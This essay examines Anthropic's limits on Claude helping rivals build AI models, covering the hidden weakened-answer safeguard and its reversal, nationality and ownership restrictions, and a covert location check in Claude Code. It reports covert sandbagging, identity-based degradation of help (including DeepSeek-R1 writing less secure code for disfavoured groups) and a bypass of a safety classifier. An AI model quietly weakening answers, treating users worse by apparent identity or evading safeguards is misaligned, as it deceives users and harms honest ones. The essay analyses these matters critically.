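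Anthropic named three ways of limiting this help. *Prompt modification* changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its answers in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra parameters, which the company could switch on only for flagged requests. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully". Anthropic gave no example of a weakened answer.

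The engineer with the frozen training run could have triggered this safeguard, because the fault was in distributed training code. Fable 5 might then have listed common causes of such freezes instead of finding the actual cause in the log, and the engineer would probably have concluded that the problem was hard.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would weaken the responses to 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be 3 percent.

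### Anthropic's reasons for a limit

Anthropic gave its reasons in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It had raised this concern in a February risk report, and admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Anthropic didn't name these developers, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that it was thinking especially of Chinese rivals.

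This reason depends on how useful the help is. In the same card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A smaller gain could still matter to a rival. But if Fable 5 wasn't transforming research at Anthropic, which has plenty of chips and people who know the model well, withholding part of its help probably wouldn't slow anyone else much. The reason seems stronger for future models.

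Anthropic's other reason was that its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models. Its consumer terms prohibit developing any competing product with the service and give training AI models as an example. Such terms mainly restrain people who obey them, so a university lab whose lawyers read the contract may avoid Claude while a company with thousands of fraudulent accounts keeps using it. Anthropic wrote that enforcing the ban with software avoids helping those most willing to break it.

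That is a good argument for some kind of technical enforcement. But a classifier whose only input is the request can't distinguish between these two users, so it also restricts the university if the university uses Claude.

### The reversal

The complaints began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from both open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the limit visible, then published the revised system card on 11 June.

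Under the new policy, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and users would see a notice each time. Developers using Claude through the API would get a refusal with a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation for originally hiding the limit. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed the company to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic now called hiding the limit the wrong tradeoff.

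A user who sees a notice after every failure can keep rewording a forbidden request until one version gets past the classifier. If each new wording has a 20 percent chance of getting through, the user has an 89 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. To reduce that to 10 percent, the classifier must let through only about 1 percent of attempts. The easiest way to do this is to flag everything that looks remotely similar to a forbidden request, which catches more harmless work. If the limit is hidden, the user can't easily tell which of the ten answers came from the full model, so the developer can tolerate more misses.

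Deliberately poor help is harder to detect for some requests than for others. A kernel made slow on purpose would be fairly easy to notice, because an engineer can time it against one from another model. Poor advice about a data mixture is much harder to detect, because a proper test might take a whole training run. Publishing the policy also gave serious rivals a reason to check the model's answers.

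Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version of the limit. The change let harmless users see when they were being limited, but it may also have limited them more often.

### Objections to the secrecy

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the best model in the world could no longer be trusted for building models. He called an AI misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without telling its user. Willison, a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

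Anthropic had published the policy and expected it to affect very few requests, but nobody outside the company could know which ones. A researcher working near the policy's boundary would have to doubt every disappointing answer, including the many that the safeguard had not affected.

Hidden limits can also leave a user worse off than an outright refusal, because a user who is refused can switch to the next-best tool, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may keep relying on it. Suppose an open model multiplies a lab's effective labour by 1.4, as in the earlier example, and a secretly weakened Fable 5 multiplies it by 1.2. If labour's share of the gain is again 25 percent and the weakening affects all the lab's work, the lab produces about 4 percent less research than it would with the open model, since (1.2/1.4)^0.25 is about 0.96. The 1.2 is invented, but any figure below 1.4 makes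 the counterfactual uplift less than 1. Bad advice can also waste chips, which does the most harm to a lab with few of them.

Anthropic may have wanted this effect on a reckless rival, but an academic whose request the classifier flagged by mistake would have been affected in the same way and couldn't have reported the error.

The secrecy also seemed to contradict Claude's *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it trains the model to have. Under the constitution, Claude doesn't always have to explain why it declines a request, but it should say when it isn't helping fully. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the commitment that Claude should either do its best or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

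Forethought thinks the limit plausibly ran against the constitution. Anthropic could argue that the constitution governs what Claude chooses to do, whereas the company's software imposed this limit. This defence is weak, because users rely on the answers they receive and can't see whether the model or the software around it held something back. Forethought suggests that companies write "system specs", which would cover the model's training and everything else that shapes an answer.

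Forethought is more worried about the precedent than about Fable 5. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or less impartial for members of one political party, and governments could press it to do so. Anthropic disclosed its policy, but another company might not. Forethought therefore wants companies to pledge not to use such interventions without disclosing them, and to describe any disclosed ones prominently. Outsiders would find a pledge hard to check, but it would give employees a clear standard to hold their company to.

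Secretly weakening Claude's answers could also hide a safety problem. Anthropic's card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. If Claude did this, a developer that knew about the hidden limit might attribute the bad answers to company policy and not report them.

Making the limit visible answers most of these objections. Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern, but thought the change had not fully restored trust.

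### Objections to any limit

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Critics who agreed had several reasons, and they apply to the visible version too.

The limits could harm researchers who aren't competing with Anthropic. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project, Goldman reported. Anthropic says its classifiers have a narrow target and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. Most medical AI projects probably don't involve the restricted tasks. But a university group training a model on 64 chips needs distributed training code, and so do safety researchers who want to test how changes in training affect a model's behaviour.

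Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, that harmless machine-learning work can set off the classifier. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to its verification programs for fuller access, but Anthropic doesn't list a similar program for people who train models. An academic whose request is flagged can reword it, send feedback or accept a weaker model's answer, which will often be good enough.

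Critics also complained of commercial self-interest. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies hype safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert accused Anthropic of mixing reasonable safety policies with tactics to entrench its market position.

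Anthropic's own definition of the restricted work supports the critics, although a company can profit from a policy and still be right about the risk. Its guide for programmers describes the category as help with developing "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. This definition applies regardless of a developer's safeguards, so it covers a very careful competitor but might not cover a careless state program that never sells its model. If safety were the only reason for the limits, Anthropic could exempt developers that met a published safety standard, though this would be difficult to administer and rivals might not want to show Anthropic their plans.

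Some critics feared that the limit would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier keeps moving and the imbalance grows. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who took the limit to mean that Anthropic trusts nobody else to do AI research.

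Howard's objection is stronger than the complaint about profit because it holds even if Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating AI development overall, but a limit that applies only to outsiders leaves Anthropic, one of the fastest developers, unrestricted. The short 14-day wait Anthropic announced in November partly addresses this because it restrains the company's own researchers.

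Still, the limit alone gives Anthropic little power while other companies sell comparable assistants. It would matter much more if they all adopted similar limits, because researchers without their own frontier model would then depend on open-weight models for this work. Any gap between those models and the leading labs' internal models would be harder to close.

The limit also may not slow well-resourced rivals, because they have many other assistants to choose from. OpenAI and Google have their own frontier models, so losing some of Fable 5's help barely affects them. Chinese labs can use their own models, GPT or an older Claude. Zhipu switched to an older Claude when Fable's safeguards got in its way. The limit probably hurts small labs and academics most, since they have the fewest alternatives, yet they are the least likely to pose the risk Anthropic described.

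Anthropic's data retention may give large companies another reason to avoid Fable 5. The Decoder reported that Anthropic keeps the model's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run the new classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this. A rival lab would have even more to lose if its prompts revealed secret training methods to Anthropic.

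### What applied by late 2026

The visible limit later spread to other models, but unevenly.

| Model | Release | Limit on frontier model development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first version | 9 June | Hidden | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer |
| Fable 5, revised | 11 June | Visible | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Mythos 5, for vetted partners | 9 June | None | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | None | – |
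| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Visible | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Visible, for a small set of tasks | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Probably visible, but unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The last column describes Anthropic's apps. On the API, Claude refuses a flagged request unless the customer has set up another model to take over.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers, but only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

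By October, Anthropic had changed its list of restricted work for Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still mentions distributed training and chip design, but its third example is now writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* likewise gives kernels for some AI chips as an example of restricted work for Opus 5.5.

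Anthropic doesn't name the chips, but Huawei's Ascend would be an obvious candidate. If Ascend is included, the limit covers the help most likely to matter to a lab under export controls. A limit on kernels for such chips would also affect far fewer academics than a limit on training code. But "non-standard" could equally include chips from Google or Amazon, in which case the limit would affect many ordinary customers.

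The limit on Fable 5 looks much weaker because Opus 5 has no limit on frontier model development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates its AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. From 24 July, a user refused help by Fable 5 could switch to Opus 5 and get help of roughly the same quality. The limit had therefore withheld Fable 5's general research ability for about six weeks, though Fable 5 may still have been better at particular tasks.

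Opus 5.5 follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes the model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Opus 5 takes over when a request is flagged. Anthropic seems to hold back only what its newest models add to the previous generation. This may slow a follower slightly at each release, but the follower can still get very capable help.

It is less clear what applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic probably kept the limit, since it had applied it to both earlier Fable models and extended it to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by describing safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, without mentioning model development. The omission proves little, because the launch announcement for Fable 5 also left out the limit. Fable 5.2 is also missing from the late-November list of models with classifiers in Anthropic's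 guide for programmers, but that list can't be complete, since Fable 5.2 certainly has safeguards.

Users can now see when the limit affects them, but Anthropic still does little to publicize it. The opening pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 name biology and cybersecurity as the restricted areas. The safeguards section of the Opus 5.5 page omits model development, while a note about test scores mentions that Opus 5 completed the flagged tasks. A researcher choosing a model could easily miss the policy until the first notice appeared, so the disclosure is less prominent than Forethought wants.

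The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A student who uploads a long technical report on training infrastructure could therefore trigger one with an innocent question about it. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back.

Anthropic charges for these refusals even when Claude produces no answer, to discourage people from probing the classifier. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents, and 10,000 such requests cost $1,000. That expense could deter a student but not a company that spends millions on chips.

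The company justifies the charge by saying that false alarms are least common for frontier model development, biology and distillation. But false alarms can be rare even when many flags are wrong. If the classifier flagged 300 of every million requests, matching the original estimate of 0.03 percent, and half of those were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.015 percent. Anthropic would have to publish the share of flagged requests that were harmless to show how precise the classifier is.

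### Other developers' terms and practice

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their services to build competitors. OpenAI's terms ban using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API ban using the service for that purpose. Read literally, these bans cover more than distillation. A lab that trains a rival model with training code GPT wrote is arguably using output to develop a competitor.

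The companies differ mainly in enforcement. OpenAI and Google have acted against distillation, but neither seems to have announced a classifier for ordinary questions about training infrastructure or chips. OpenAI evidently didn't block all such work, since Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write their Ascend kernels. A lab that can't get help from Claude may therefore get it from another American company, whatever that company's terms.

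Developers of open-weight models can set terms too, but some allow what Anthropic forbids. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to distil it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve other large language models. Starting with Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this if developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

The developer of a downloadable model can't check each request as Anthropic does, whatever the licence terms, because the model runs on the user's machines. The developer could train the model to refuse certain tasks, but a lab that knows how to train models could probably remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

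## Should the help depend on who is asking?

Anthropic's limit on frontier model development depends on the task, but other rules depend on the person or company asking. A government can forbid an AI company to serve certain people, the company can refuse them an account, and the model can give a worse answer to someone who seems to work for a rival lab or a foreign state. These three have very different information about the user. A government can investigate a company's owners and an AI company can ask for a passport, while a model usually has only the text of the conversation.

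### A legal order based on nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

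The government was worried about hacking, not about rivals building models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, helps explain why separating users by nationality would have been hard. Many people use Claude through another company's software. If a nurse types a question into a hospital program that passes it to Claude, Anthropic knows which customer is paying but not the nurse's nationality. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States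 can also count as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

On 30 June, the government lifted the order restricting foreigners' access. It had already let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that checks everyone's requests, whatever their nationality. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

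Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, so they are poorly suited to a flaw that anyone can exploit. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order locked out foreign employees of the company that had to fix the flaw. Export controls make more sense when the worry is that a particular foreign company or state will get ahead.

### Company rules on location and ownership

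Anthropic's own rules mostly concern where users are and who owns their company. It has long refused to serve some regions, including China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) prohibited this. It excludes any organisation that companies from an unsupported region control, including any they own more than half of, directly or indirectly. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore is therefore ineligible even if all its staff are Singaporean.

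Anthropic gave two main reasons for blocking Chinese-controlled firms from Claude. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff want. The companies could also use Claude to advance their own AI, for example through distillation. Anthropic put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The rule also handicaps some of Anthropic's competitors, but giving up that much revenue suggests that the security concern is sincere.

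Ownership fits the first reason better than nationality does. A parent company in Beijing can give orders to its subsidiary, but not to a Chinese citizen who works at a Canadian hospital. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also judges a customer by its ultimate parent. Ownership fits the second reason less well, because most Chinese-owned companies don't build large models, and the rule excludes a Chinese-owned furniture maker along with Moonshot.

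Anthropic began asking some users in April 2026 for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, to enforce its rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first major chatbot company to do so. Persona, an outside company, holds the documents, and Anthropic says it won't train models on them. An ID check can confirm a person's name and nationality, but not who employs them or what they will do with an answer.

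Some users think Anthropic has been closing accounts because of the holders' nationality. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who relied on Claude Code for work, lost access immediately after verifying with a Russian passport. Claude is available in New Zealand. Another Russian user who lost an account seems to have been in Russia, where Claude isn't available, so the location rule could explain that case. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

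Chinese passport holders describe mixed results from Anthropic's account checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported on a user whose account passed one review on 31 October and was closed after another on 12 November, the day an updated policy took effect. Others kept their accounts after similar checks. Anthropic doesn't appear to ban all Chinese nationals, but the evidence is a handful of user posts, and the company hasn't published how many accounts it has checked or closed.

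### The hidden check in Claude Code

Anthropic also tried to identify some users without telling them. In mid-2026 a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 found that Claude Code had contained a hidden check since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the check ran when someone connected through a proxy, an intermediary server. It tested whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI lab.

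Claude Code recorded the result in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request, by slightly changing the date format and replacing an apostrophe with one that looks almost identical. Users wouldn't notice the changes, but Anthropic could read them. The release notes didn't mention the check, and the programmers had disguised the code so that a simple text search wouldn't find it.

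Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said the check was an experiment from March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since built better defences and had been meaning to remove it. The team then removed the check.

LegitMichel777 called the hidden signal a fundamental violation of trust, especially in a program that can read a user's files and run commands. He also thought skilled attackers could easily get around it. China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform linked to the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Alibaba had already announced its ban. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports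 Anthropic's reply that people in China were never supposed to be using the product.

Anthropic's answer is fair about access, since a company that refuses to serve a region has to find out where its users are. But it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic could have stated in its terms that Claude Code checks location, without listing the exact signals. A time zone is also a much better clue to where a computer is than to whether its owner builds language models.

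The Decoder describes the signal as a way to inform Anthropic, not to change Claude's answers. But because the signal was in the system prompt, Claude received it too. A company could use the same channel to make a model less helpful to certain people. Forethought warns of a similar risk, that hidden changes could target a demographic group or even one person.

### What a model can tell from a conversation

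Suppose the engineer with the frozen training run sends Claude an error log, some code and a question in Chinese. Claude has several clues about who the engineer is, but none of them is conclusive.

| Clue | What it might suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated employer | The user's lab or government | The model can't check it, and most people never mention it |
| Language | The user's country | People write Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore and California, and many engineers in China write in English |
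| File and folder names | The project or company | A folder called "qwen" may belong to anyone who has downloaded Qwen |
| Hardware in the logs | The size and location of the lab | Universities also use Huawei chips, and a Chinese lab may rent Nvidia chips abroad |
| The task | What the user is trying to build | Many kinds of organisation need the same code |

The task is the most reliable clue to who is asking, because someone who wants a kernel for a Huawei chip has to ask for one. But it identifies the work better than the person doing it, since several of the Ascend studies came from university researchers who published their methods.

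What users say about where they work or study is better evidence when it raises concern than when it reassures. Anyone can claim to be a student, and if that claim got people extra help, those who weren't students would make it too. Hardly anyone falsely claims to work for a missile laboratory. But if saying so led to worse help, people who do work there would stop mentioning it, and such statements would soon be useless as evidence.

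An AI company can find out more about who is asking than its model can. It can ask for company records, look up owners, see how customers pay and compare traffic across thousands of accounts. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns partly through patterns that no single conversation would reveal. A company can also contact a customer and wait a week for an answer, while a model has to respond within seconds or minutes.

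### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate test would mostly flag the wrong people if the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with training code, and 100 of them work for a lab that the company wants to exclude. A test that catches 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 would flag 95 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Only about 9 percent of the 1,094 flags would be right.

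In general:

share of flags that are right = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of askers who are targets, c is the share of targets the test catches, and f is the share of other people it flags. The table shows how the result changes.

| Targets among askers | Targets caught | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
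| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 91% |

The third row shows what might happen after targets learn which clues matter. The last row is closer to a request that few people outside the largest labs would send.

These numbers are invented, and clues in a conversation would usually be less accurate. If 90 percent of targets and 5 percent of everyone else wrote in Chinese, fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged for writing in Chinese would be targets.

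A second check helps a great deal if it uses new evidence. Suppose the company asks all 1,094 flagged people for proof of where they work, and this check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. It would flag about 90 of the 95 targets again but only 10 of the 999 others, so 90 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. A model that rereads the same conversation gets no new evidence, so the second reading helps much less.

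Whether to act on a 9 percent chance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example of the frozen training run, the best assistant saved the engineer two hours compared with a free model. Refusing everyone the test flags would delay the targets by a total of 190 hours and other people by almost 2,000. Refusing is worthwhile only if delaying a target by an hour is worth more than ten hours of other people's work. That could easily be true for help with a biological weapon, where one success might kill thousands of people. For help with a training bug, anyone in favor of refusing would have to argue that the target's progress is very dangerous and that the delay would matter.

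### Models that treat people differently by accident

Several research teams have tested whether models answer differently when only the user's apparent identity changes. They were mostly looking for unintended bias, but their results also suggest what might happen if a company deliberately let a model judge its users.

The test closest to technical help is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike. Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and repeated each task five times. Another language model judged whether the code had serious security flaws, and agreed with a human expert on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

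CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention a client, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made its code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so this behaviour came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

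Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure of 27.2 percent means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With so many descriptions, a few large differences would appear by chance, so the pattern across several politically sensitive groups is more convincing than the Tibet figure or any other single figure.

The pattern extended beyond Beijing's critics. In results CrowdStrike shared in September 2025, R1's code for the Islamic State was flawed 42.1 percent of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, compared with a baseline of about 23 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. R1 refused 61 percent of the Islamic State requests, as most people would want. But writing bad code is a strange way to handle the rest, because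 the user may not notice the flaws, and they could harm the people whose data the program holds.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected unrelated work. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, training a model to be less helpful to Chinese AI labs might also make it write worse software for Chinese users who have no connection to those labs.

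Users' nationality had an uneven effect on the accuracy of an older Claude model. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports tests that put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus was less accurate for highly educated users from Iran than with no biography, but more accurate for equally educated users from China. For these users, the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3 barely varied by country.

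Education and language skills mattered more. Claude refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no information about the user. For some less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions about nuclear power and anatomy that it answered for others. A state weapons program would presumably employ educated people, so these refusals mostly affected users who were unlikely to work for one.

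Models can also guess one trait from another. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 refused 76 percent of requests for conservative arguments from liberal users and 44 percent from conservative users. It treated fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals than most, for no obvious reason. A model that can infer politics from a football team could also infer a connection to a government from a surname or a university, and the user would not know why the answer got worse.

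A language model can respond very differently to a user who states an identity than to one who writes in a dialect associated with it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Google's Gemma 3 to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive subjects. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man, usually by asking for the full prompt or changing the subject, and 116 times when the user wrote in African American English instead.

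Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but most of the difference seems to come from stating an identity, since Gemma evaded the task only 95 times when the request was in standard English with no biography. The Chinese model in the study, Qwen3-VL, never refused.

Not every test finds unequal access. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with requests for career advice from simulated users of different ages and genders, some born in the US and some immigrants. Neither model refused anyone, although GPT-4 hedged more when advising younger men. Career advice is harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse. They may discriminate more on requests they are already close to refusing.

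Most of these models are old, and none of the studies tested help with training language models. CrowdStrike's method would work well for testing this. A researcher could send the same broken training code to current assistants, vary whether it is said to come from Stanford, Moonshot or a defence ministry, and run each proposed fix. A difference in how often the fixes worked would be strong evidence that the quality of help depends on who is asking.

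### The case for treating askers differently

The same answer can do different amounts of good and harm depending on who receives it. A kernel for Huawei chips might let a restricted lab use idle hardware, or it might help a student finish a course. If a company has good evidence that a customer is building surveillance tools for a secret police force, it would be odd to ignore that evidence because the latest request looks ordinary.

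Checking identity can also let a company help more people. Suppose 600 of the 999 people flagged by mistake work at universities and can prove it. If the company restores their access, the limit affects only 399 harmless users, and the share of restricted users who were flagged correctly rises from 9 to 19 percent. Anthropic already has such verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the government used the same idea when it restored access to Mythos 5 for infrastructure operators first.

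A policy that ignores identity completely also has drawbacks. If a company can't tell a hospital's security team from a criminal, it has to give both the same level of help. After the June order, Anthropic chose to be more cautious, and programmers with harmless bugs got more false alarms.

This argument is strongest when the company gives verified users extra help. It is weaker as a reason to reduce help for unverified users, because most of them are harmless and many can't easily prove it. A student in Nairobi may have no employer to vouch for her, and a start-up may not want to explain its plans to a potential competitor.

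### The case against letting the model decide

If a model gives worse help to people who seem to belong to a suspicious group, it mostly harms honest people, because they mention their employer, write in their own language and leave their project's real name in the files. They may then learn to withhold such details, including some the model needs. For example, it can't fix a kernel properly without knowing which chip the kernel runs on.

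Nationality is a particularly poor basis for deciding whom to help, since a Chinese citizen may be doing safety research in London while an American works for a lab in Beijing. A rule based on nationality could also affect a large share of machine-learning researchers, because so many of them are Chinese. Companies have to obey the laws that already restrict some things by nationality, but those laws aren't a reason for the model to add restrictions of its own.

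A model's mistakes are also harder to correct. The Russian user in New Zealand at least knew the account was gone and could complain, even if complaining didn't help. Someone who gets a slightly worse answer because their writing sounds foreign has no decision to appeal. The company might not notice either, because the mistakes would be spread over millions of conversations.

Making the help depend on who is asking would probably bring little benefit, since followers have other assistants and often their own models. A government that wants to slow a rival can restrict its supply of chips, and the company that provides the model can close the rival's account. Having the model guess who is asking adds little to these measures and leads to far more mistakes than they do.

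Companies don't catch everyone, though, and a conversation with a model sometimes reveals things the company doesn't know. If a user says that they are stealing a competitor's model or that their software will track dissidents, Claude should take that into account. The concern is the stated purpose, which would be just as bad whatever country the user came from.

### One policy for everyone who might send the message

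A model can instead give the answer that would be best as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message, without having to determine who actually sent it.

The people who ask for help with a frozen training run include students, banks, start-ups, leading labs and a few restricted labs. Most want the same harmless fix, and the restricted labs could get a similar one elsewhere, perhaps a little later, so the best policy is to help everyone properly. Most people who ask for instructions that would help someone release a dangerous virus may also be curious or well-meaning, but one bad user could do so much damage that the best policy is to refuse them all. The company can make exceptions for scientists it has checked.

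Under this policy, the model still considers details that change who is likely to be asking. Very few people would ask how to keep a training run stable on 50,000 chips, so the model can reasonably infer that the sender works for a large lab. If helping such labs is dangerous, the model's developer can openly restrict the task for everyone, as Anthropic has done. That restriction may or may not be wise, but it doesn't require guessing the user's nationality.

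A user's stated employer should rarely change Claude's answer to an ordinary technical question. If Claude would fix a bug for someone who didn't mention an employer, refusing someone who did would mainly penalise people for being open about where they work. Refusing someone who states a plan to hurt people is different, because almost nobody with a harmless purpose would state one, so Claude would turn away very few honest users.

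The model has to estimate who sends each kind of message, and it could get this badly wrong. It might think that half of all questions about Huawei chips come from military labs when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Anthropic can check such estimates against its account records, and it could publish rough figures for the tasks it restricts. It can also tell the model when it has verified a customer, so that a cancer researcher with approved access gets a full answer without having to persuade the model.
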